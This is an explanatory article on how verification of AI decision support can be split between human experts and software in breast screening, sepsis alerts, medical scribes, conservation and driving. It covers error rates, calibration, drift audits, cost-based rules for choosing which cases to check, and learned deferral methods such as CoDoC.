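# Dividing verification between human experts and AI in high-stakes decisions

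## What does it mean to divide the work of checking?

Decision support is software that gives an expert information, a prediction or a recommendation for a decision. Doctors, ecologists, pilots and drivers all use some form of it, and all of it is sometimes wrong. Its outputs therefore need verification, which means checking whether they are correct and fit for use before, or soon after, anyone acts on them. A person or a second machine may do this, and very often people and machines share the work under rules set by a hospital, park authority or carmaker.

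In breast cancer screening, for example, a woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Before a radiologist opens the image, an AI program scores it from 1 to 10, giving higher scores to images that look more like cancer. The radiologist studies the image, sees the score, and either clears the woman or marks her examination for discussion. If colleagues share the concern, the clinic calls her back for more tests.

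The work here involves four jobs. The program produces an answer. The radiologist checks it, or should, by looking at the breast tissue as well as the number. Someone then decides whether to recall the woman, and in many screening programs a consensus conference of several readers makes that decision. Finally, if a cancer surfaces a year later in a woman the clinic had cleared, someone has to take responsibility for the result. A person can easily do some of these jobs without doing the others. A radiologist who signs off an image without looking at it has made the decision and will be responsible for it, but has checked nothing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, give the usual reason for leaving the final decision with experts such as clinicians and teachers, which is that they bear responsibility for the people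 affected. That reason supports giving experts the decision, but it doesn't show that they are good at checking.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report something that is. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader or program finds. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The base rate is how common the condition is among all cases.

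*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark, reports that the first radiologist to read an image had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. The table applies these real-world figures to 10,000 hypothetical women, 60 of whom have cancer. That base rate of 0.6% is close to the detection rates in a large Swedish screening trial, whose two arms found 5.0 and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

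| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader raises an alarm | 38 found | 219 false alarms | 257 |
| Reader clears the woman | 22 misses | 9,721 correctly cleared | 9,743 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 38 of the 257 alarms are real, about one in seven. False alarms outnumber real ones because the reader wrongly flags 2.2% of a very large healthy group, not because the reader is careless. If the base rate were 6%, the same reader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce 382 true alarms and 207 false ones, so about two in three would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when cancer is this rare. A program that cleared every woman would be right 99.4% of the time, against 97.6% for the reader in the table, but would miss every cancer.

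The figures also show that checking alarms is very different work from checking clearances. A reviewer finds a real cancer in about one of every seven alarms, but has to open about 440 cleared images for each missed cancer.

A clinic might save work by reviewing only the images the program is unsure about, but this requires the program's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A score from 1 to 10 need not correspond to a fixed probability of cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports scores for 13,896 examinations, a sample deliberately enriched with cancers. Of the 2,155 examinations with the top score, 1,002 were cancers, or 46%. In a population with 60 cancers per 10,000 women, the same score would mean cancer about 5% of the time, if the healthy women in the sample are typical. Another 26 cancers had the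 lowest score, 1. Software updates also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program and reports that the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer to 93.5%.

### The basic arrangements

Most ways of sharing the work are versions of the following six.

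- A person checks every output. The software proposes, and nothing takes effect until an expert has looked.
- The software sorts the cases and a person checks some of them. Passing a case from the AI to a person by a set rule is known as deferral. A milder form varies the amount of human checking: in MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned above, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.
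- The software checks the person. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how this worked in a study named ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and a high enough score then sent it to the consensus conference even if neither of them had picked it out.
- The software acts and a person audits a sample. An ecologist might let a program label a season of camera-trap photographs and recheck a few hundred at random. The audit estimates the error rate but leaves most of the individual errors where they are.
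- A person supervises in real time, like a driver who watches the road while the car steers and brakes.
- A person steps in only when the system signals for help. That person is then the fallback, the person or procedure that takes over when the system cannot continue. The standard levels of driving automation turn largely on whether the driver must watch throughout or may wait for such a signal.

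Real programs mix these arrangements. In MASAI, radiologists read cases that the software had already sorted by score, and it also supported them during the reading. Results from one arrangement do not carry over to another, so whether AI improves screening can be answered only for a specified division of the work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three prospective studies but advises against using the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions. MASAI used the software to sort cases, ScreenTrustCAD's arrangements included using it in place of one of two radiologists, and a Korean study gave it to radiologists who read alone.

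### Early work on people and machines

Engineers and psychologists were asking how to divide work between people and machines long before software could read an X-ray. Around 1950 the psychologist Paul Fitts led a team that planned research for the US Air Navigation Development Board, and the team's list of what people and machines each do better is still named after him. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951) lists six advantages for people: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. It lists five for machines: speed and force, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

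The list is dated, since clinics now give mammography software the task of perceiving patterns. In 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, record that remark but defend the list as a fair approximation of what people do automate. They also describe a more serious objection, which they attribute to Sidney Dekker and David Woods among others. On this view, people and computers have no fixed strengths for a designer to trade off, because handing a task to a computer changes the work that remains. De Winter and Dodou reply that designers can never use theories of this kind to decide whether to automate a given function. The reply is reasonable, but the objection has more force for verification, because a radiologist who reads an image after seeing the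 software's score is no longer doing quite the same job as before.

A less famous part of the 1951 report considered automatic air traffic control with people as monitors, and judged it one of the worst work situations for keeping anyone alert. The team argued that a monitor who must take over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic picture in the moments before it. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that would stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their evidence was mixed. They cited Norman Mackworth's experiments on attention, but conceded that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion and noted that men did monitor electrical substations. Still, the worry about alertness carries over to mammography screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based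 mammography screening* reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer.

The other early contribution is a scale of ten "levels of automation". It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people supervise partly autonomous underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most for checking. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterward. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a designer can set the level separately for acquiring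 information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a mammography program may rank high on the scale for analysis and low for choosing an action.

The levels describe authority, and a person can have authority without being able to check anything. Suppose a clinic gave its radiologists ten seconds to veto each of the program's verdicts. This would be level 6, and the radiologists would formally have the last word. But *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which reading a mammogram took about two and a half minutes, with or without AI. The level also doesn't predict how well people check when they have time. Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results among level 4 studies on whether experts show automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to overlook what it fails to flag.

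### Why conservation, medicine and driving

*Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* summarizes discussions among computer scientists, ecologists and conservation practitioners at an October 2022 workshop organized by a research center at Harvard University. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) likened the high risk from errors in conservation to that in healthcare and self-driving cars, and argued that AI should aid the expert's decision, not replace it. They also asked how often people need to verify the results for a system to be reliable enough to use, a burden that accuracy scores leave out, but they left the question open.

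Their main example is ElephantBook, which helps a small group of experts track more than 2,000 individual elephants. Rangers photograph an animal, the system combines the experts' own descriptive codes with computer vision to search over 50,000 images for the likeliest matches, and the experts verify them. A person can check every identification because the software has narrowed the search. Xu and colleagues want developers to judge such systems on accuracy and human time together.

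The white paper's one-sentence comparison to medicine and driving holds better for the stakes than for the conditions of checking. The clearest difference is how much time there is to check. The 1951 air-traffic report cites an experiment in which blindfolded, disoriented pilots needed about a second and a half to begin correcting the aircraft once they could see again. A car at 100 kilometers an hour travels about 40 meters in that time. The fields also differ in when anyone learns the correct answer. The Danish researchers could confirm it with a biopsy or 24 months of follow-up, whereas a conservation team may have to send someone to the site, and in much ecological work the truth is hard to establish at all.

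That makes error rates hard to know in conservation. Xu and colleagues warn that models often lose much of their accuracy under distribution shift, when the cases they are used on differ from those they were built on, and that conservation models are often most useful in places where this happens. An error rate measured in one landscape may be a poor guide to the error rate in another. The table compares the three fields, with breast screening representing medicine.

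| | Conservation | Medicine | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to check | Often hours to months; much less when rangers must respond to a threat | Minutes per image | Seconds or less |
| How soon the truth emerges | After a field visit, or never | After a biopsy, or up to two years of follow-up | At once in a collision; a near miss may leave no record |
| How rare errors are | Varies with place and species; often nobody has measured it | 22 misses and 219 false alarms per 10,000 women in the example above | Serious errors are rare per kilometer, small corrections are constant |
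| Whether anyone can undo a wrong decision | Staff can correct a mistaken identity in a database, but an extinct species is gone | More tests can clear a false alarm; a missed cancer has had time to grow | Braking or steering may rescue a bad maneuver until the moment of impact |

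## Which errors justify a human check?

People can correct only the errors they can find, and whether they can find an error depends on where the evidence is. It may be in the case itself, as when a radiologist looks at the spot a program has marked and sees healthy tissue. It may be in source material the checker doesn't have open, such as the recording of a consultation. Some errors show up only as a rate across thousands of cases, so someone who reviews one case at a time won't see them. The table sorts the main kinds of AI error by where the evidence is found.

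| Kind of error | Can a person see it in a single case? | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Often, by examining the patient or image | Review of each alarm |
| Miss | Only by examining a case that nothing has flagged | A second look at cleared cases, or later follow-up |
| Failure under distribution shift | The mistake, perhaps, but not its cause | Alarm and error rates by site, machine and period |
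| Fabricated content | Sometimes, if it is implausible | Comparing each statement with the source |
| Omission | Not from the output alone | Listing the facts in the source and looking for each one |
| Slow decline | No | Comparing outcomes over the years |
| Accurate answer, wrong for the goal or the patient | Yes, if the person holds the missing fact or value | An expert who knows the case, or an audit against the real goal |

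### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American hospital software company, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version before any independent team had evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

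The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible alert threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because the AUC describes only the ranking, a hospital can't tell from it how many of its alerts will be false.

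When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

A false alarm takes up a nurse's or doctor's time, while a miss can delay treatment of sepsis, which is found in one in three patients who die in hospital. That difference could justify eight evaluations per case, but most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received timely antibiotics anyway. The model flagged only 183 who did not, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

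As with cleared mammograms, the misses are harder to check than the alarms, because no alert sent staff to the 1,709 patients the model missed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the model was in routine use without anyone recognizing how badly it performed, and that clinicians who see alerts one patient at a time cannot judge a model's performance across a population. Bedside staff may well have known that most alerts were false, though the validation did not survey them. But they could not have worked out the miss rate, because that requires a count of the sepsis cases that never triggered an alert, which no one on a ward has.

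Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

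### Invented and missing facts in medical notes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note for a clinician to sign. Its errors should be easier to check than a sepsis score, because each one is a specific statement or omission in a specific note.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. No real patients took part. The team used 57 recorded British consultations with actors, 45 simulated American ones and 40 scenarios of its own, and gave the scribes no patient records. AI models then did most of the counting. One model went through the 565 notes twelve times, looking for a different type of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It flagged 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter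 for importance. Two models from different developers checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, but many describe the same mistake, and by one estimate there were about 265 distinct errors.

At least one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%). Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8%. The rate ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across individual scribe products, but these figures can't be used to rank them because they did not all receive the consultations in the same way. Wrong statements, such as an incorrect dose, made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%.

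Two of the scribes added physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Another note gave the patient's name as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

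The clinician who made the telephone call can catch the imaginary examination by remembering the call. A colleague who opens the record a month later has no memory of the call, and the findings look like any others. The aspirin allergy is harder to catch, since nothing in the note looks odd and even the original doctor may not recall the answer. A dependable way to check for fabrication is to compare each statement in the note with the recording or transcript.

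An omission leaves no suspicious sentence to look up. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the scribe's note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis. To catch such an omission, a checker has to start from the consultation, list the facts that came up, and look for each one in the note.

AI, too, is poor at catching omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI judges with access to the transcript rated pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the sound one when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Instructing the AI to list the facts and then check each one helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods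 still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other objective errors. A human check may therefore catch omissions that an automated one misses, provided the person has the transcript or a fresh memory of the conversation.

The census's headline rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues had one of their models review 1,295 of the candidates again, with instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It upheld 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The strict standard also favors errors that are easy to prove. Under it, 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications were upheld,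 but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, so the census's figure of 23.1% is probably low.

Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 findings. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 that she saw. These results are less reassuring because the two also upheld all 13 rejected candidates that the team had mixed in, turning down only one of 46 items overall. Perhaps nearly everything they saw was a genuine error, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged. The exercise cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also had no clinician-written notes for comparison and did not test what a doctor would catch before signing. Its authors build evaluation tools commercially, though they used none of their own products in the census.

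### Errors that exist only in aggregate

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe a clear case of distribution shift. In 2023 they ran Google's mammography program at two London screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen its threshold using 2016 data. After about two weeks the program was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team raised the threshold, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10% in the following weeks.

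A radiologist who opened one of the surplus recalls would have seen a false alarm of the kind screening always produces. Only the recall rate showed a general problem. Equipment can have a similar effect. In older images from the same study, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer type of machine and 6.3% of women imaged on its predecessor. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels across 498 British systems, but did not measure their effect on AI results. The sepsis model also performs differently from place to place. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases with the second version required a threshold score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. If a hospital borrowed its threshold from elsewhere, the threshold could be badly wrong without any single alert looking strange.

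Performance can also decline in one place over time. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million people for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to data from 2016 through 2020. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,288 more false alarms. Overall accuracy was 89.9% at both the start and end of the period, so monitoring that figure alone would not have revealed the decline.

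The decline was more abrupt than the word "drift" suggests. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and they link the later fall mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic. The formula still ranked people almost as well as before. The base rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and with sensitivity unchanged, that alone would account for more than three of the four percentage points.

No clinician could have seen this decline by looking at individual patients. When a flagged veteran stays well, that doesn't show the score was wrong, since more than 80% of flagged veterans stayed well even in the best years. By a standard statistical calculation, a clinic would need to follow about 1,300 flagged patients before the change and another 1,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18.3% to 14.3%. Assigning a second reviewer to every case would not help, because the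 reviewer would see the same uninformative cases. Detecting the decline requires an audit, in which someone collects the outcomes and compares them across periods, sites and machines.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the chest X-rays that software has cleared as normal without their review. The paper warns that waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, because staff seldom file them for medical devices. Yet monitoring in radiology often relies on such ad hoc methods, including informal comments from users, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026).

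Some useful audits are simple. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 radiology algorithms of its own, and a weekly count of how often each one ran showed that two had stopped, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) in *State of the AI*. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the images no longer reached the algorithm. Other audits are harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues found so much variation from week to week that real drift would be hard to detect, particularly with so few cancers. Software can flag changes in incoming images without waiting for outcomes, but *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) points out that a detectable change does not necessarily make the results worse.

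### Accurate answers to the wrong question

Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for additional care. The developers wanted to find the sickest people but used health spending as a proxy for illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. Using data on 49,618 people, the auditors ran a simulation and estimated that replacing spending with a direct measure of illness would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

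The algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do, so it would have scored well in an audit of how accurately it predicted spending. The first sepsis model had a related fault. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who validated the model, explains that Epic relied on billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. An audit can find such errors only if it measures the outcome that people care about, and experts in the field should choose that outcome.

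At other times the goal is sound but the system lacks something that a particular expert knows. A doctor who knows that a patient has refused an operation can immediately reject a recommendation to operate. The system may also neglect values that a particular expert holds. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that the team built in 2023 to answer questions about the new United Nations treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. When asked how countries would share the benefits of marine genetic resources, the chatbot consistently praised the treaty's fairness and largely ignored the difficulties that poorer countries would have in making the arrangement work. A negotiator from one of those countries could see the problem in a single answer, but a reader who shared the chatbot's slant might think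 it a good summary. The underlying model is long out of date, so the example is weak evidence of how often current systems make this kind of error.

### Are high stakes enough?

A human check of an AI's output is justified only if the checker can find the error, and checkers make errors of their own. The importance of the decision isn't enough to justify a check, though people often argue that it is.

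Suppose a share *e* of the AI's answers are wrong, and a checker corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers but spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The check reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker who catches half of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones will correct 25 and spoil 28 or 29. Higher stakes alone don't change whether the check helps, because if every error becomes ten times as harmful, the benefit and the damage both grow tenfold. But if misses are more harmful than false alarms, a checker who prevents a few misses and adds many false alarms may do good even though the total number of errors rises. It also becomes harder for a check to reduce errors as AI improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to spoil.

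Some evidence suggests that experts do lose good answers that a model would have given. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested the model as an aid rather than the physicians as checkers, and it used only six cases and a model since superseded. It also did not establish why the physicians gained so little. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that having a doctor check a model's answers can only help.

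Experts also miss errors, and some of these will be shared errors, which the expert would have made without the AI. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. False alarms by the automated reviewer may explain part of that gap. Even so, regulators already rely on the clinician's check. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary.

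High stakes justify spending more on verification, but the check has to suit the error. A hospital worried about invented allergies in AI-written notes could show doctors the transcript beside the note when they sign it. If it is worried about missed sepsis, it would do better to count the patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert.

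## Which cases should a person check, and how much checking is worth its cost?

A check is worth doing when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost plus the harm it is expected to do. For a single case, this depends on six quantities. The example values are in dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI's answer is wrong | Varies by case |
| d | Chance that the checker corrects a wrong answer | 0.6 |
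| L | Loss from an uncorrected error | 10,000 |
| c | Cost of the check | 20 |
| h | Chance that the checker overturns a right answer | 0.01 |
| M | Loss from overturning a right answer | 5,000 |

If nobody checks the case, the expected loss is p·L. If someone does, the expected loss is the cost of the check, c, plus p·(1 − d)·L for errors that survive it, plus (1 − p)·h·M for right answers that it spoils. Checking is the cheaper option when

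p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·h·M

With the example values, the left side is 6,000p and the right side is 20 + 50(1 − p). They are equal when p is 70/6,050, or 1.16%. A hospital with these costs should check every answer that has more than a 1.16% chance of being wrong and accept the rest.

A check costs $20 in the checker's time, but when the answer is right, it also carries an expected loss of $50 from the chance of spoiling it. Even if the checker's time were free, a check would be worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong answer was above 0.83%. Higher stakes alone again change little. If L and M were both ten times as large, the threshold would fall only to 0.86%. The checker's skill matters more, since lowering d from 0.6 to 0.3 doubles the threshold to 2.3%.

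The rule also shows the value of knowing which answers are doubtful. Suppose 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and checking all of them yields a net benefit of $51,000. If the AI can separate 900 answers with a 0.5% chance of error from 100 with a 15.5% chance, checking only the 100 yields a net benefit of about $86,800, because checking the other 900 would lose an average of about $40 per answer.

A less doubtful case can be a better one to check if the checker is more likely to correct an error in it. A blurred photograph might have a 10% chance of a wrong answer, but if the checker could correct only one such error in 20, checking it would have an expected benefit of $50 and an expected cost of $65. A sharper photograph with a 2% chance of error would be worth checking if the checker had the usual 60% chance of correcting an error (d = 0.6), because the expected benefit would be $120 and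 the expected cost $69. When there are too few checkers for all the cases worth checking, they should start with those where the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by the most.

In practice, d and h have to be measured in real checkers, and L and M involve judgments such as how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Because a miss and a false alarm do different kinds of harm, a program's positive and negative answers usually need separate thresholds.

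### The reject rule and learning to defer

The oldest rule of this kind is the reject rule, which C. K. Chow developed in papers of 1957 and 1970. It lets a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, reject a case instead of answering. If each rejection costs a fixed amount c and each error costs L, the classifier should reject any case where its chance of being wrong exceeds c/L. This is the cost rule for a checker who corrects every error and introduces none. In the hospital example, the reject rule gives a threshold of 0.2%, so the hospital would also check cases with a chance of error between 0.2% and 1.16%, where its real checkers cost more than they save. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* that research in this tradition ignores how accurate the person who receives the rejected case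 is.

Learning to defer also accounts for the expert's accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits David Madras and colleagues (2018) with presenting deferral as a way to make the human and the AI jointly more accurate and fair, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) with combining learning when to answer and learning what to answer into a single problem. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state that the AI should ideally defer when the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right on the case. If the AI is 80% sure of two X-rays, and the expert is right 95% of the time on images like the first but 70% on images like the second, only the first should go to the expert, whereas the reject rule would treat both the same way.

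This, too, is a special case of the cost rule. If checks are free and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the rule reduces to p·d > (1 − p)·h, which is exactly the condition for an expert to be more likely than the AI to be right. With the example's d and h, the condition holds when p is above 1.64%.

To learn such a rule, a program needs past cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. It should minimize the sum of its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. This sum is hard to train on because it changes in jumps, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth measure that has the same best solution. Their method treats "defer" as another possible answer, and training raises that answer's score on cases the expert got right.

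### CoDoC and its successors

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial AI product, and regulators may forbid it. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues developed mainly at Google and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, therefore leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small second model that decides whether to use the AI's answer. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that the second model uses no images and learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

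CoDoC uses these facts to estimate, for every possible AI score, how much better or worse the clinician does than the AI, with an adjustable weight on sensitivity relative to specificity. It defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. Typically the AI decides when its score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides in between. An earlier method searched for the two cutoffs that worked best on past cases. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective test in which a system of that type had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for radiologists alone. But when past cases include few cancers, many pairs of cutoffs fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few chance results don't determine the cutoffs. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, and CoDoC did better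 on a small one.

The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. British screening uses double reading, in which two readers judge the same case, with a procedure to settle disagreements. In one setting, CoDoC deferred to double reading for some women and let the AI decide for the rest. Sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for double reading alone, and specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%. Human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, though these specificities imply about 21%.

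A second setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count that specificity as no worse than double reading because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. At the cancer rate in this group, the change would find about five more cancers per 10,000 women and cause about 100 more false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends on L and M, not on the statistical margin.

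The CoDoC team also tested its method with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using images of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The method improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three programs but did not help the two strongest, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. Even when the researchers trained it on the test answers and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, it could barely improve on those two. No rule based on the score could have done much better. A hospital can run the same analysis on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

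All of this was a simulation with old records. The clinicians had read the images as part of their normal work, without the AI. In a real deferral system, they would see only the cases that were difficult for the AI, and knowing this might change how they read them. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical and say that none of it took place in clinics.

Later evidence on learned deferral is mixed. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, note that researchers in this field usually simulate the expert. They instead used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, pooled into one composite reader because different radiologists had read different images. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Standard learning to defer was no more accurate than the AI alone,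 at 92.0%. A version that could also send a case to a radiologist with the AI's advice reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases.

That result needs confirmation, since it is the best of about 40 combinations of method and input on a small dataset. The winning method did equally well when its only input was which condition the question was about, so it may have learned little more than that radiologists are better at some conditions and the AI at others. If so, a hospital could write much of the rule as a short list of which conditions go to radiologists and which to the AI.

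CoDoC seems not to have had a prospective trial, but a simpler fixed rule has. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a Spanish study of 31,301 women. It compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which software cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. Leaving mammograms unread cannot find additional cancers, so the gain must have come from the AI-supported reading of the others. The trial therefore shows that the strategy as a whole is workable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deferral.

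### When the confidence figure is wrong

The cost rule needs an accurate probability of error, and an AI's stated confidence may not provide one. Suppose a program reports 99.5% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, but only 97% are right. The hospital in the example would leave them all unchecked and expect five errors, when there are 30. Checking them would have yielded a net benefit of about $111,500. An underconfident program also wastes money, because it sends correct answers to people who occasionally change them to wrong ones. Calibration matters most where it is hardest to verify. The difference between 99.5% and 97% determines whether anyone checks a case, but it takes hundreds of cases with known answers to tell the two apart.

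CoDoC avoids part of this problem because it learns from past records what each score has meant, but that meaning can change. Kelly and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on 2016 data produced far too many recalls in 2023. The program still ranked images as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both periods, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. Accuracy can vary as well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average area under the curve for AI alone at about 0.89, but estimates that a new program could see anything from 0.73 to 0.96.

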